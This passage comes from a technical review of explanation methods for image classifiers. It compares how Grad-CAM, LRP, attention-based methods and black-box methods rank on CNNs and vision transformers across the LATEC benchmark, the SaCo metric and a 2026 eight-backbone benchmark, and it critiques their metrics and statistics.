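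| Guided Backpropagation | 8.5 | 3 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Input×Gradient | 10 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 6 |
| Plain gradient | 11.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| LRP | 11.5 | 13.5 | 2 | 11 |
| KernelSHAP | 13 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| LIME | 14 | 13.5 | 14 | 12.5 |

The appendix describes the differences as minor. That is fair for faithfulness, where the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.72, but not for robustness, where it is only 0.35. Without the three CAM methods and LRP, the correlations rise to 0.84 for faithfulness and 0.90 for robustness, so the description fits the remaining ten methods well. The four omitted methods include Grad-CAM, which is one of the methods people are most likely to use.

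Klein and colleagues suggest that CAM methods rank differently on CNNs and transformers because a CNN's last convolutional layer and a transformer's last layers may not represent the same kind of information. They recommend averaging maps from several layers, which makes the result somewhat less sharp. But Score-CAM uses the same features as Grad-CAM, and its faithfulness ranking hardly changes. It gets its weights by masking the image, whereas Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ get theirs from gradients, so the gradient weights may explain the change in ranking better than the features do. Grad-CAM's weights are the classifier's own on CNNs that average their last feature grid, but not on DeiT.

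The code also differs. Grad-CAM normally keeps only positive values, but on DeiT, Klein and colleagues use absolute values because the maps would otherwise often be empty. This turns evidence against the class into evidence for it. It is unknown how much of Grad-CAM's fall comes from this change.

LRP's rules differ even more. The CNN version uses the γ- and ε-rules, while the DeiT version uses a rule that passes back only positive contributions and doesn't preserve total relevance on a transformer. Klein and colleagues recommend Chefer's method instead. LATEC doesn't include AttnLRP, whose rules for attention and normalisation were designed for this problem, so its LRP result shouldn't be applied to AttnLRP.

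LATEC's evidence about transformers on images comes from one network, DeiT, a plain ViT with a class token. Method rankings on the two CNNs are generally closer to each other than to the ranking on DeiT. In 2026, Nishankar and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about transfer, using eight backbones and five metrics. This need not contradict LATEC, which tested no hierarchical transformer and whose averages can hide changes on single metrics.

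### Complexity and localisation

The three complexity metrics rank the methods almost identically, but Klein and colleagues trust these metrics least. LRP ranks first on all three. Grad-CAM and attention rollout have mean ranks of 12.0 and 15.7, even though their maps look more focused and less noisy to people.

All three metrics flatten the map into a list of numbers, which discards each pixel's position. A compact blob of 500 equally bright pixels gets the same score as 500 equally bright pixels scattered over the picture. A smooth Grad-CAM blob usually covers more pixels than a few specks, so it counts as more complex. The metrics' perfect agreement shows only that they share this weakness. Klein and colleagues recommend new metrics or careful user studies. The complexity column above is best read as a measure of how few pixels a map marks.

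LATEC leaves out localisation because measuring it requires labelled boxes. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a method's maps fall on the target in an image, such as retinal damage or an aeroplane.

### Later studies that use or question LATEC

In *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*, Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026) reused LATEC's ranking approach and 3D code on a DenseNet, a CNN that predicted cancer recurrence from medical scans. They compared 13 methods on 163 patients and added six metrics for how well the maps match the tumour. Expected Gradients again ranked first for robustness, but its mean faithfulness rank was 7.7 out of 13, slightly worse than average. Score-CAM (4.5), Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (both 4.7) had the best faithfulness ranks.

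These differences are hard to interpret because the faithfulness ranks had a spread of 3.5 to 5.0, and random ranks from 1 to 13 would have a spread of about 3.7. The network was also only moderately accurate, and the study tested no transformer. The study does provide some of what LATEC lacks, because it also ranked the methods by how well their explanations matched the tumour. Integrated Gradients had the best mean rank on this measure too (2.2). The plain gradient also ranked well on it (4.7) but poorly for faithfulness (8.4).

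Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) came to a different view of occlusion in *DocXEval*, a larger benchmark on scanned documents. They tested 13 methods with 17 metrics on four document models and found occlusion the most faithful overall. Several of their faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly, though they judged infidelity and monotonicity unreliable. Before applying the metrics, they summed each method's scores over whole words or image patches, so that coarse and fine maps had the same resolution. LATEC doesn't do this, which may be one reason its metrics disagree so much about occlusion. But scoring by region also favours occlusion, because it works by removing regions, so neither result settles how good it is.

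*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites LATEC as evidence that conflicting metrics make rankings unreliable. It also cites a study by Duan and colleagues in which the ranking of eight methods varied markedly between architectures and datasets. That result counts against LATEC's claim about transfer.

Elangovan and Ting's own experiment compares three CNNs on chest X-rays by measuring how much each network's maps overlap before and after fine-tuning. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each cell separately, InceptionV3 was the most stable (0.78, against 0.70 for DenseNet201). With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was the most stable (0.69, against 0.64 for InceptionV3). Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, but ResNet50V2 was the least stable with both methods. The result is still a good reason not to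 compare networks using only one method's maps, even when all the networks are CNNs.

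## Methods built for transformers against general ones

Chefer's LRP method ranks at or near the top on a plain ViT in LATEC, FunnyBirds and the single-patch test, but it has little or no lead over the best general methods.

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) found a much larger advantage for transformer-specific methods. They compared ten methods on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, using ImageNet and the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They proposed a new metric and had no explanation method of their own to favour.

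### How SaCo scores a map

Their main objection to deletion tests is that the removals pile up. By the time the test reaches the lowest-scored pixels, the rest of the picture has gone, so it never directly compares the top tenth with the bottom tenth. Their metric, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), hides one group of pixels at a time:

1. Sort the pixels by score and cut the list into *K* equal groups, usually ten, with the highest scores in group 1.
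2. Add up the scores in each group to get $s_i$.
3. Replace the pixels of group *i* with the picture's mean value, leave the rest intact, and record the drop $d_i$ in the predicted class's probability.
4. For every pair of groups, take the gap between their total scores. Add the gap if the higher-scored group causes at least as large a drop as the other, and subtract it if not.
5. Divide the result by the sum of all the gaps.

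As a formula,

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*F* runs from −1 to 1. Suppose three groups have total scores of 6, 3 and 1, and hiding each one lowers the probability by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 respectively.

| Pair | Gap in scores | Drops | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
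| Groups 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.5 and 0.1 | +3 |
| Groups 1 and 3 | 5 | 0.5 and 0.3 | +5 |
| Groups 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.1 and 0.3 | −2 |

The coefficient is (3 + 5 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. If the drops were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, the map would again have one pair in the wrong order, but that pair's gap would be 3 and the coefficient would be 0.4. Counting the pairs without weighting them by their gaps would give the same result in both cases.

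SaCo uses the size of the scores but only the order of the drops, so a drop of 0.301 against 0.300 counts as much as 0.9 against 0. Like occlusion, it also has trouble with redundant evidence. On the zebra picture, with one patch per group, every drop is 0 and every tie counts as correct, so even a map that marks only the grass gets a perfect 1. Exact ties must be rare on real networks, but tiny differences between drops could still decide the result.

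### What happened to random maps

Wu and colleagues also evaluated maps that gave every pixel a random score. Three of the four older metrics they used remove the highest-scored pixels in steps of 10% and track the accuracy, the probability or the log-odds. The fourth removes the lowest-scored pixels first. On these metrics, random maps scored about as well as real ones and beat some established methods, including Chefer's LRP method. With SaCo, random maps scored close to 0 on all three datasets, while most real methods scored above 0.

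One of their examples, a photograph of a linnet, shows how the older tests can fail. Removing the top 30% of pixels lowered ViT-B's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the order came from Chefer's LRP method, raw attention or random numbers. Removing more pixels could then lower it very little. A random order scatters the removed pixels over the whole picture, and scattered holes may do more damage than one large hole, as they did on ResNet-50.

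SaCo's near-zero score for random maps does not prove that it ranks real methods correctly. Each group in a random map is a similar mixture of pixels, so any pair is about as likely to be in the right order as the wrong one, and *F* averages 0 by construction. This does give SaCo a sensible zero point, which the older metrics lack. Its rank correlations with the four older metrics were only 0.18 to 0.22, while the correlations among those four averaged 0.48. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that SaCo measures something the others miss, but it could also mean that SaCo is noisier on single pictures.

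Stassin and colleagues seem to contradict the finding about random maps, which did poorly on all six faithfulness metrics in their tests on ViT-B/16. However, they appear to read one of the metrics, pixel-flipping, backwards. It is a form of deletion, so a smaller area under the curve is better, but they count a larger one as better. A "poor" result for the random map on that test would mean that deleting pixels in its order destroyed the prediction quickly, which is what Wu and colleagues found.

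### Which methods came out ahead

The table gives the SaCo scores on ImageNet, averaged over the three transformers. Chefer's 2021 method is the simpler one that multiplies attention weights by their gradients. Partial LRP uses relevance to weight the attention heads, and ATTCAT combines token features, gradients and attention.

| Method | Made for transformers | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
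|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer's 2021 method | Yes | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Chefer's LRP method | Yes | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| ATTCAT | Yes | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Partial LRP | Yes | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Attention rollout | Yes | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Raw attention, last layer | Yes | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | No | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | No | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
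| CP-LRP | Yes | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP | No | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Transformer-specific methods rank highest, but CP-LRP scores about as badly as a random map. Noise may explain this, since Achtibat and colleagues more than doubled CP-LRP's faithfulness in their tests by using a different propagation rule. The ranking also depends on the number of groups, as ATTCAT is sixth with five groups but almost matches the leader when there are 20.

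To find out what made the attention methods work, Wu and colleagues compared four variants with ten groups. The last layer's attention scored 0.18 alone and 0.38 when multiplied by its gradients. Combining attention from all layers scored 0.25 without gradients and 0.46 with them. Gradients roughly doubled the score, while using every layer added 34% without gradients and 20% with them.

Attention alone does only a little better than Integrated Gradients. Methods that combine attention with gradients do much better, but general methods also use gradients. Some of the gain probably comes from class information, because gradients make a map specific to a class and SaCo tracks the probability of one class.

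The comparison also included few general methods, leaving out SmoothGrad, Expected Gradients and all black-box methods. Of the black-box methods, Occlusion would probably have done well, because it hides one region at a time, as SaCo does.

Grad-CAM's low score also depends on the version. Wu and colleagues used the attention-head version, which scored 0.11. It differs from the variant that scored 0.38 mainly in averaging each head's gradient over the patches before multiplying, so that step may explain most of the difference. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) reviews 175 papers and finds that most don't fully specify how they adapted the method. It also shows that different adaptations can give substantially different maps for the same network and picture.

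### A broader comparison without a winner

Stassin and colleagues included more general methods, among them RISE, SmoothGrad, Score-CAM and Integrated Gradients. Their transformer-specific methods included rollout, both of Chefer's methods and Transformer Input Sampling (TiS). TiS drops sets of tokens and records the class score, much like RISE but without a fill value. It doesn't use attention weights.

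Stassin and colleagues used 14 metrics on 2,000 ImageNet pictures and found no overall ranking. The only two metrics that agreed were the average and maximum versions of the same sensitivity measure. The faithfulness metrics separated methods poorly. On faithfulness correlation, the averages of all the real methods differed by at most 0.029, and the metric scored one of two closely related transformer methods above the other in at most 54% of pictures. They conclude that averaging the metrics into one ranking is unfounded, so their study favours neither family.

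They did find that Grad-CAM produced the same map for two different classes, which fits its chance-level contrastivity on the FunnyBirds ViT.

### Newer methods and their chosen rivals

Researchers keep proposing transformer-specific methods, and the first evidence usually comes from the inventors. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, introduced BiCAM, which gives patch *j* in one layer the score

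$$m_j = \sum_h \alpha^h_j \,\big(v^h_j \cdot g^h\big).$$

Here $\alpha^h_j$ is a softened version of the class token's attention to the patch in head *h*, $v^h_j$ is the patch's value vector, and $g^h$ is the gradient of the class score at the class token's output from that head. BiCAM sums these scores over the last eight of ViT-B/16's 12 layers and keeps negative values, which mark evidence against the class. Unlike the token version of Grad-CAM, BiCAM keeps each patch's attention weight.

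Su and Luo blacked out one patch at a time and, like Blücher and colleagues, scored the difference between the two removal orders, so a higher score is better. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382, AG-CAM 0.369, Chefer's LRP method 0.340 and attention rollout 0.269. BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM, which also combines attention with gradients, is only 0.013. AG-CAM did slightly better than BiCAM when the most important patches were removed first.

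None of the baselines was a general method, so these results can't show whether BiCAM beats plain Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or RISE. Su and Luo also chose settings that gave the best localisation on another dataset, PASCAL VOC. With those settings, BiCAM's faithfulness there was 0.463, compared with 0.475 with all 12 layers or 0.490 with softer attention.

*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) includes Grad-CAM in its comparison. Its own method, DAP, is attention rollout with a Grad-CAM map built in. At every layer, DAP multiplies the attention to each patch by that patch's Grad-CAM score, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The table gives deletion / insertion scores on 800 ImageNet images.

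| Network | Rollout | Chefer's LRP method | Grad-CAM | AG-CAM | DAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 0.187 / 0.533 | 0.162 / 0.542 | 0.211 / 0.494 | 0.123 / 0.601 | 0.200 / 0.510 |
| ViT-S | 0.327 / 0.583 | 0.243 / 0.643 | 0.205 / 0.689 | 0.195 / 0.703 | 0.209 / 0.696 |
| ViT-B | 0.397 / 0.654 | 0.309 / 0.703 | 0.248 / 0.748 | 0.235 / 0.759 | 0.249 / 0.755 |
| ViT-L | 0.564 / 0.694 | 0.609 / 0.632 | 0.383 / 0.795 | 0.379 / 0.794 | 0.398 / 0.798 |

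DAP performs far better than rollout on ViT-B but almost the same as the Grad-CAM map it contains. Multiplying a finished rollout map by Grad-CAM once worked almost as well as multiplying at every layer. Given only the top 10% of patches ranked by either version, the network kept 63% of its original confidence.

The other columns are more informative because they cover methods that Jo and colleagues did not invent. Grad-CAM beats Chefer's LRP method on the three larger networks, the reverse of the SaCo result, and loses to it on the smallest. AG-CAM beats Grad-CAM on the three smaller networks and is about level with it on ViT-L. This supports transformer-specific methods, though the margin on ViT-B is only about 0.01.

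Ayyar and colleagues compared their statistical filtering of attention with AttnLRP, rollout, two other attention methods and Grad-CAM, the only general method. They also included a random map and a fixed blob in the centre of the picture, which few of these papers do. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, the class-specific version of their filter scored 8.33 on a test that compares the two removal orders. AttnLRP scored 8.69, the centre blob 1.26 and the random map 0.02. On photographs of Mexican buildings, their filter had a deletion score of 0.28 and Grad-CAM 0.41. The filtered maps were also a better match than Grad-CAM's for where people looked, but that doesn't show what the network used.

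### The case for general methods

The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues is a useful check on these inventors' tests because it was designed to examine the tests themselves. It used the token version of Grad-CAM. With attention masking, Grad-CAM had an insertion score of 0.637 and gradient attention rollout 0.621, with overlapping error bars. Two other transformer-specific methods, Grad-SAM and GMAR, scored about 0.53, close to the random map's 0.505. HiResCAM, which leaves out Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients, scored 0.583, lower than Grad-CAM, so that averaging may not be harmful in every version.

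General methods can also be applied to more networks. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, tried to extend relevance propagation to Swin, PVT-v2, MaxViT and EfficientViT. They sort a transformer's operations into four types, each with its own propagation rule, so that a new design built from the same operations needs no new rules. Without these additions, the relevance from AttnLRP summed to zero on four of five such networks and to about three times the class score on the fifth. The maps still highlighted the objects, so a localisation test would not have detected the failure.

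They also compared maps with sampled Shapley values for image regions. On Swin, the rank correlation was 0.53 for HiLRP and 0.52 for Grad-CAM, a difference well within the error bars of about 0.06. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP reached 0.42 and Grad-CAM only 0.08, so a method that can run on a network may still produce a poor map. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.19 and 0.28 on the three networks tested.

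In the Pointing Game, LIME scored between 0.80 and 0.94 on all ten networks, including two CNNs. HiLRP scored between 0.70 and 0.98 on the eight transformers. The paper reports that HiLRP had the smallest spread, but LIME varied less in the paper's own table. The Pointing Game is an easy test on these pictures, so LIME's consistency is only modest evidence of quality.

HiLRP has no results on the two CNNs, and rollout and Chefer's methods can't run on them. If a study explains a ResNet with Grad-CAM and a ViT with Chefer's method, any difference between the maps could come from the methods instead of the networks. Black-box methods and pixel gradients avoid this problem. It makes sense to use one of these on both networks when comparing a CNN with a ViT, even if a transformer-specific method would give a somewhat better map of the ViT.

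## The 2026 controlled benchmark

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods in a benchmark of eight networks. Eleven of the methods run on all eight, so the team could compare a CNN with several kinds of transformer using the same methods. They drew maps for 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. The networks are one CNN (ResNet-50), the plain ViT-B/16, and six networks from five later designs: EfficientViT (B1 and B2), MobileViT-v2, MaxViT-S, PVT-v2-B2 and Swin-B.

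Six of the methods use gradients with respect to the input pixels: the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and Expected Gradients. Two are CAM methods (Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++), and three hide parts of the image (occlusion, RISE and LIME). The last two, attention rollout and AttnLRP, run only on ViT-B/16, bringing the total to 90 combinations of method and model. Every map explains the network's predicted class, and the preprocessing and metric settings are the same throughout.

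Nishankar and colleagues conclude that method rankings from CNNs do not reliably transfer to transformers. Their tables support a narrower conclusion for localisation, where most of the changes in ranking come from the two CAM methods and the two EfficientViTs.

### Localisation against boxes and outlines

Each cell below gives the Pointing Game score and then, if the benchmark measured it, the share of the map's energy inside the object's exact outline. Higher is better for both.

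| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MobileViT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.90 / 0.55 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
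| Plain gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 / – | 0.76 / – | 0.78 / – | 0.92 / – | 0.88 / – |
| LIME | 0.94 / – | 0.87 / – | 0.86 / – | 0.90 / – | 0.90 / – |
| Random point / constant map | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

The boxes in the Pointing Game are large and usually include the centre of the image, so almost any compact map that favours the centre scores a hit. Eight of the eleven methods score at least 0.92 on ResNet-50, so the metric barely distinguishes them. Always choosing the centre of the image would have been a harder baseline to beat than choosing a random point.

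Grad-CAM's perfect score on Swin-B means only that the map's peak was always inside the box, and about half of the map's energy still lies outside the object. Against exact outlines, no method scores above 0.60 on any backbone, and VarGrad matches or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight. The outline test covers only four gradient methods and the two CAM methods, so it can't show how LIME or occlusion would compare.

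The plain gradient and Input×Gradient produce poor maps on ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, though the outlines show that these maps contain some information about where the object is. Their Pointing Game scores, between 0.56 and 0.67, are close to chance, but they put 28 to 35% of their energy inside the outline, compared with 18% for a constant map.

### Why Grad-CAM loses the object on EfficientViT

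Grad-CAM does badly on both EfficientViTs. It scores 0.70 in the Pointing Game and 0.39 against the outlines on B1, and 0.55 and 0.27 on B2. In the example pictures, it highlights the corners and the background. The networks still seem to rely on the objects, since SmoothGrad scores 0.92 in the Pointing Game on both, and occlusion scores 0.96 on B1 and 0.88 on B2.

Nishankar and colleagues argue that linear attention lets every cell of the last grid draw on the whole image, which makes the features so uniform that Grad-CAM's peak no longer lands on the object. In 20 images, the coefficient of variation of the energy across the grid was 0.29 on EfficientViT and 0.56 on Swin.

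The results on other backbones are evidence against this explanation. MobileViT-v2 also uses a form of linear attention, yet Grad-CAM scores 1.00 and 0.55 on it, about as well as on ResNet-50. In the last stages of Swin-B and PVT-v2, every cell can attend to the whole grid too. The evidence supports a warning about EfficientViT, but not about linear attention in general. Grad-CAM also did badly on EfficientViT in the HiLRP study, which shares some authors with this benchmark.

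The layers after the grid could also be responsible. Any nonlinear layer between the averaged grid and the class scores would break the match between Grad-CAM's weights and the classifier's own, whatever kind of attention produced the grid. Nishankar and colleagues use only the last grid on this network, so their results can't separate these causes.

The eight networks also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and the two EfficientViTs have 9 and 24 million. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of architecture and size, and limit their conclusions to the direction of each failure. They use public checkpoints, so the benchmark controls the pictures and the evaluation but not how the networks were trained.

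### The instability of Grad-CAM++

The benchmark's most striking robustness result is for Grad-CAM++, whose average Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) is 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. A few extreme images can dominate an average, so Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test for both CAM methods on 100 images and also reported medians.

| Backbone | Grad-CAM, median (mean) | Grad-CAM++, median (mean) | Constant Grad-CAM++ maps out of 100 |
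|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 (0.32) | 0.19 (0.21) | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 (0.27) | 2.03 (18.1) | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.18 (0.20) | 0 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.15 (0.20) | 0.15 (0.18) | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.77 (1.53) | 78 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.20 (0.23) | 0.22 (0.25) | 0 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 (1.49) | 0.71 (276) | 16 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.86 (1.48) | 0.84 (1.94) | 10 |

On ViT-B/16, the median for Grad-CAM++ is about eight times that for Grad-CAM, so the problem affects ordinary pictures and not just a few outliers. The mean makes the problem look far worse because the worst picture scores 523. On EfficientViT-B1, the median for Grad-CAM++ is slightly better than Grad-CAM's, and its mean of 276 is due to a single picture that scores about 23,000.

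Under the definition of Max-Sensitivity given earlier, two maps that both run from 0 to 1 on a 224×224 grid can differ by at most 224. Scores of 523 and 23,000 are therefore possible only if some maps were not on that scale, or if the software divides the difference by the magnitude of a nearly empty map. In either case, the means are a poor measure of how much the pattern in a typical map changes.

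Grad-CAM++ differs from Grad-CAM in how it weights the feature maps. Instead of a plain average of the gradients, it takes a weighted sum of the positive ones:

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right), \qquad \alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}.$$

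Nishankar and colleagues trace the instability to the denominator of α. They argue that under global attention, the sum includes many terms with different signs, which can cancel the first part and leave the denominator close to zero. Under windowed attention, the sum would have only a few terms, so the denominator would stay safely positive.

This doesn't follow from the formula. The third derivative refers to cell (*i*, *j*) alone, so it can be moved outside the sum. That leaves a sum of activations over all the cells, and the kind of attention doesn't change the number of cells. ResNet-50 has no attention, and on every other backbone except ViT-B/16, the benchmark takes the features after the last attention layer, so no attention, windowed or global, lies between those features and the score.

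The software probably doesn't compute these derivatives anyway. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that most implementations use powers of the first derivative. Suppose that *Y* = exp(*S*), where *S* is the score before the softmax, and that *S* is locally linear in the features. With *g* for the first derivative of *S*, the second and third derivatives of *Y* are then *Yg*² and *Yg*³, and the weight simplifies to

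$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}} = \frac{1}{2 + g\,T_k}, \qquad T_k = \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}.$$

The benchmark's running times suggest that its software uses this shortcut too. Grad-CAM++ took 24.0 milliseconds per map and Grad-CAM took 26.5, which leaves no time to compute true second and third derivatives.

The denominator can still approach zero when *gT<sub>k</sub>* is close to −2. Lerma and Lucas saw this on VGG16, a CNN without attention. Most values of α were near 0.5, but over 10,000 images the extremes were about −1.4 million and 560,000. The problem can therefore occur without global attention.

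Whether it does harm seems to depend on the sign of the features. After a ReLU, as in ResNet-50's last grid, the features and *T<sub>k</sub>* are never negative. The denominator can then approach zero only where the gradient *g* is negative, and Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients. Where *g* is positive, the denominator is at least 2.

The ViT's token features can be negative, so this protection disappears. Suppose *g* = 0.01 and the 196 token values in one feature map add up to −199. The denominator is then 0.01, α is 100, and the cell adds 1 to the map's weight. If the sum shifts slightly, to −201, α becomes −100 and the cell subtracts 1. With the usual α of 0.5, the cell would add 0.005.

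Swin's features can also be negative, yet Grad-CAM++ is stable on it. Swin averages its last grid and applies a linear layer, so *gT<sub>k</sub>* is what feature map *k* contributes to the class score. The denominator is zero only if one of the 1,024 maps lowers the score by 2 on its own, which is presumably rare.

Negative features could also explain the constant maps. Grad-CAM++ normally gives feature maps positive weights, so a weighted sum of negative features can be below zero everywhere, and the final ReLU then sets the entire map to zero. Nobody has measured the denominators on these transformers, so this explanation is also a hypothesis. It could be tested by running Grad-CAM with positive gradients only, the variant in Lerma and Lucas's title, because that variant has no denominator.

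The 78 constant maps on MaxViT-S are hard to reconcile with Grad-CAM++'s Pointing Game score of 0.80 on the same network. Even if the other 22 maps all hit the box and the constant ones hit it as often as random points, the score would be about 0.70. The main tables use a standard software library and the repeat uses a minimal reimplementation, so their maps may differ.

For example, plain Grad-CAM's Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 is 1.94 in the main table but 0.27 in the repeat, which would lift it from seventh to second among the eleven general methods. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer. However, they describe both versions as using the same layer, the first normalisation layer in the last block, so the software may be the main cause.

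### Other extreme robustness scores

VarGrad's 73.5 on Swin-B is the highest average in the main table, while its average on PVT-v2 is 0.86. Nishankar and colleagues hypothesize that noise pushes information across the edges of Swin's attention windows, but this wouldn't explain VarGrad's 16.4 on ViT-B/16, which has no windows. These are means from one random seed, with no medians for comparison.

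Attention rollout is the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a score of 0.09, but its Pointing Game score of 0.64 is barely above chance. AttnLRP scores 0.93 on robustness and 0.83 in the Pointing Game.

RISE has the best average rank for robustness across the eight backbones, but that may partly reflect how the benchmark scaled the maps. RISE's sparseness is only 0.02 to 0.04, which is very hard to achieve with a smooth map that runs from 0 to 1. The raw RISE map of the zebra picture has a sparseness of 0.06, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 raises this to 0.50. If the benchmark left the constant background in RISE's maps, they would look more robust than they are.

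### Faithfulness scores that look like noise

All the average faithfulness correlations lie between −0.072 and 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the eleven general methods on each backbone and used a Friedman test to check whether some methods consistently rank higher than others. They found no evidence of a shared order (p = 0.57). The test would not detect clear differences between the methods if the metric ordered them differently on each backbone.

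A stronger reason to distrust the metric is that, for each picture, the benchmark correlated the map's scores with the changes in the network's output over just 20 random sets of hidden pixels. A correlation between unrelated quantities, calculated from 20 pairs, has a standard deviation of about 1/√19 = 0.23. The median standard deviation across pictures in the benchmark was 0.234, so the scores for single pictures vary about as much as they would with no signal. Klein and colleagues hid the same number of pixels at a time but used 100 sets.

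Averaging over 1,000 pictures should reduce this noise to about 0.007. Yet on MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ scores 0.068 and SmoothGrad −0.072, a gap far too large to be noise at that sample size. The gap would be much less surprising with 50 pictures, where the standard error is about 0.033.

The Pointing Game scores also suggest a smaller sample. On the five backbones from PVT-v2 to EfficientViT-B2, 53 of the 55 scores are even hundredths, such as 0.62 or 0.88. Fifty pictures can only produce even hundredths, while 1,000 would produce odd hundredths about half the time. Nishankar and colleagues give 1,000 pictures for every metric, and there may be another explanation, but small differences in those columns deserve little weight. With 50 pictures, Grad-CAM's 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 would have a standard error of 0.07 and would not differ clearly from the 0.61 for random points. However, the outline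 scores also show the failure on both EfficientViTs.

Faithfulness estimate, which hides 448 pixels at a time in order of their scores, gives larger values but does not clearly favor any method. Grad-CAM scores 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. The test for differences between methods gives p = 0.011, which rises to 0.055 after correcting for the five metrics tested, and Nishankar and colleagues treat the result as inconclusive.

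The faithfulness estimate, though limited, contradicts the localisation results. The plain gradient has the best average rank on this metric but the second-worst in the Pointing Game. SmoothGrad is best in the Pointing Game but ninth of eleven on faithfulness estimate.

### Running times

On one GPU, most gradient methods and both CAM methods took 21 to 40 milliseconds per map, averaged over the backbones. On ViT-B/16, rollout took 41 milliseconds and AttnLRP took 57 milliseconds. The slower methods were Integrated Gradients (0.48 seconds), RISE (0.67 seconds), LIME (1.5 seconds) and occlusion (11.0 seconds).

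Small differences between these times mean little. SmoothGrad averages several gradients but appears faster than one plain gradient (20.9 against 31.9 milliseconds), possibly because of fixed overheads or the order in which the methods ran. The gap between occlusion and RISE also depends on the number of masks and how many the software processes at once.

Nishankar and colleagues say that the slower methods offer little extra "fidelity", but they measure fidelity by the Pointing Game, which tests localisation. On the faithfulness estimate metric, RISE has the second-best average rank and occlusion the fourth-best. Grad-CAM is fast and localises well on most of these networks, but black-box methods may still be worth the extra time for someone who cares about faithfulness.

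### How far the rankings carried over

The benchmark's headline figure for transfer is an average rank correlation of 0.35 between backbones, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. It refers to the Pointing Game. One can check this from the Friedman statistic χ², because with *k* methods and *N* backbones the average correlation is

$$\bar\rho = \frac{\chi^2/(k-1) - 1}{N-1}.$$

For the Pointing Game, χ² is 34.6, so the correlation is (3.46 − 1) / 7 = 0.35. The same formula gives the correlations for the other metrics.

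| Metric | χ² | Corrected p-value | Best average rank out of 11 | Average correlation between backbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | 34.6 | 0.0007 | SmoothGrad, 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 36.8 | 0.0003 | RISE, 2.5 | 0.38 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 22.9 | 0.055 | Plain gradient, 3.1 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 8.6 | 1.0 | – | −0.02 |
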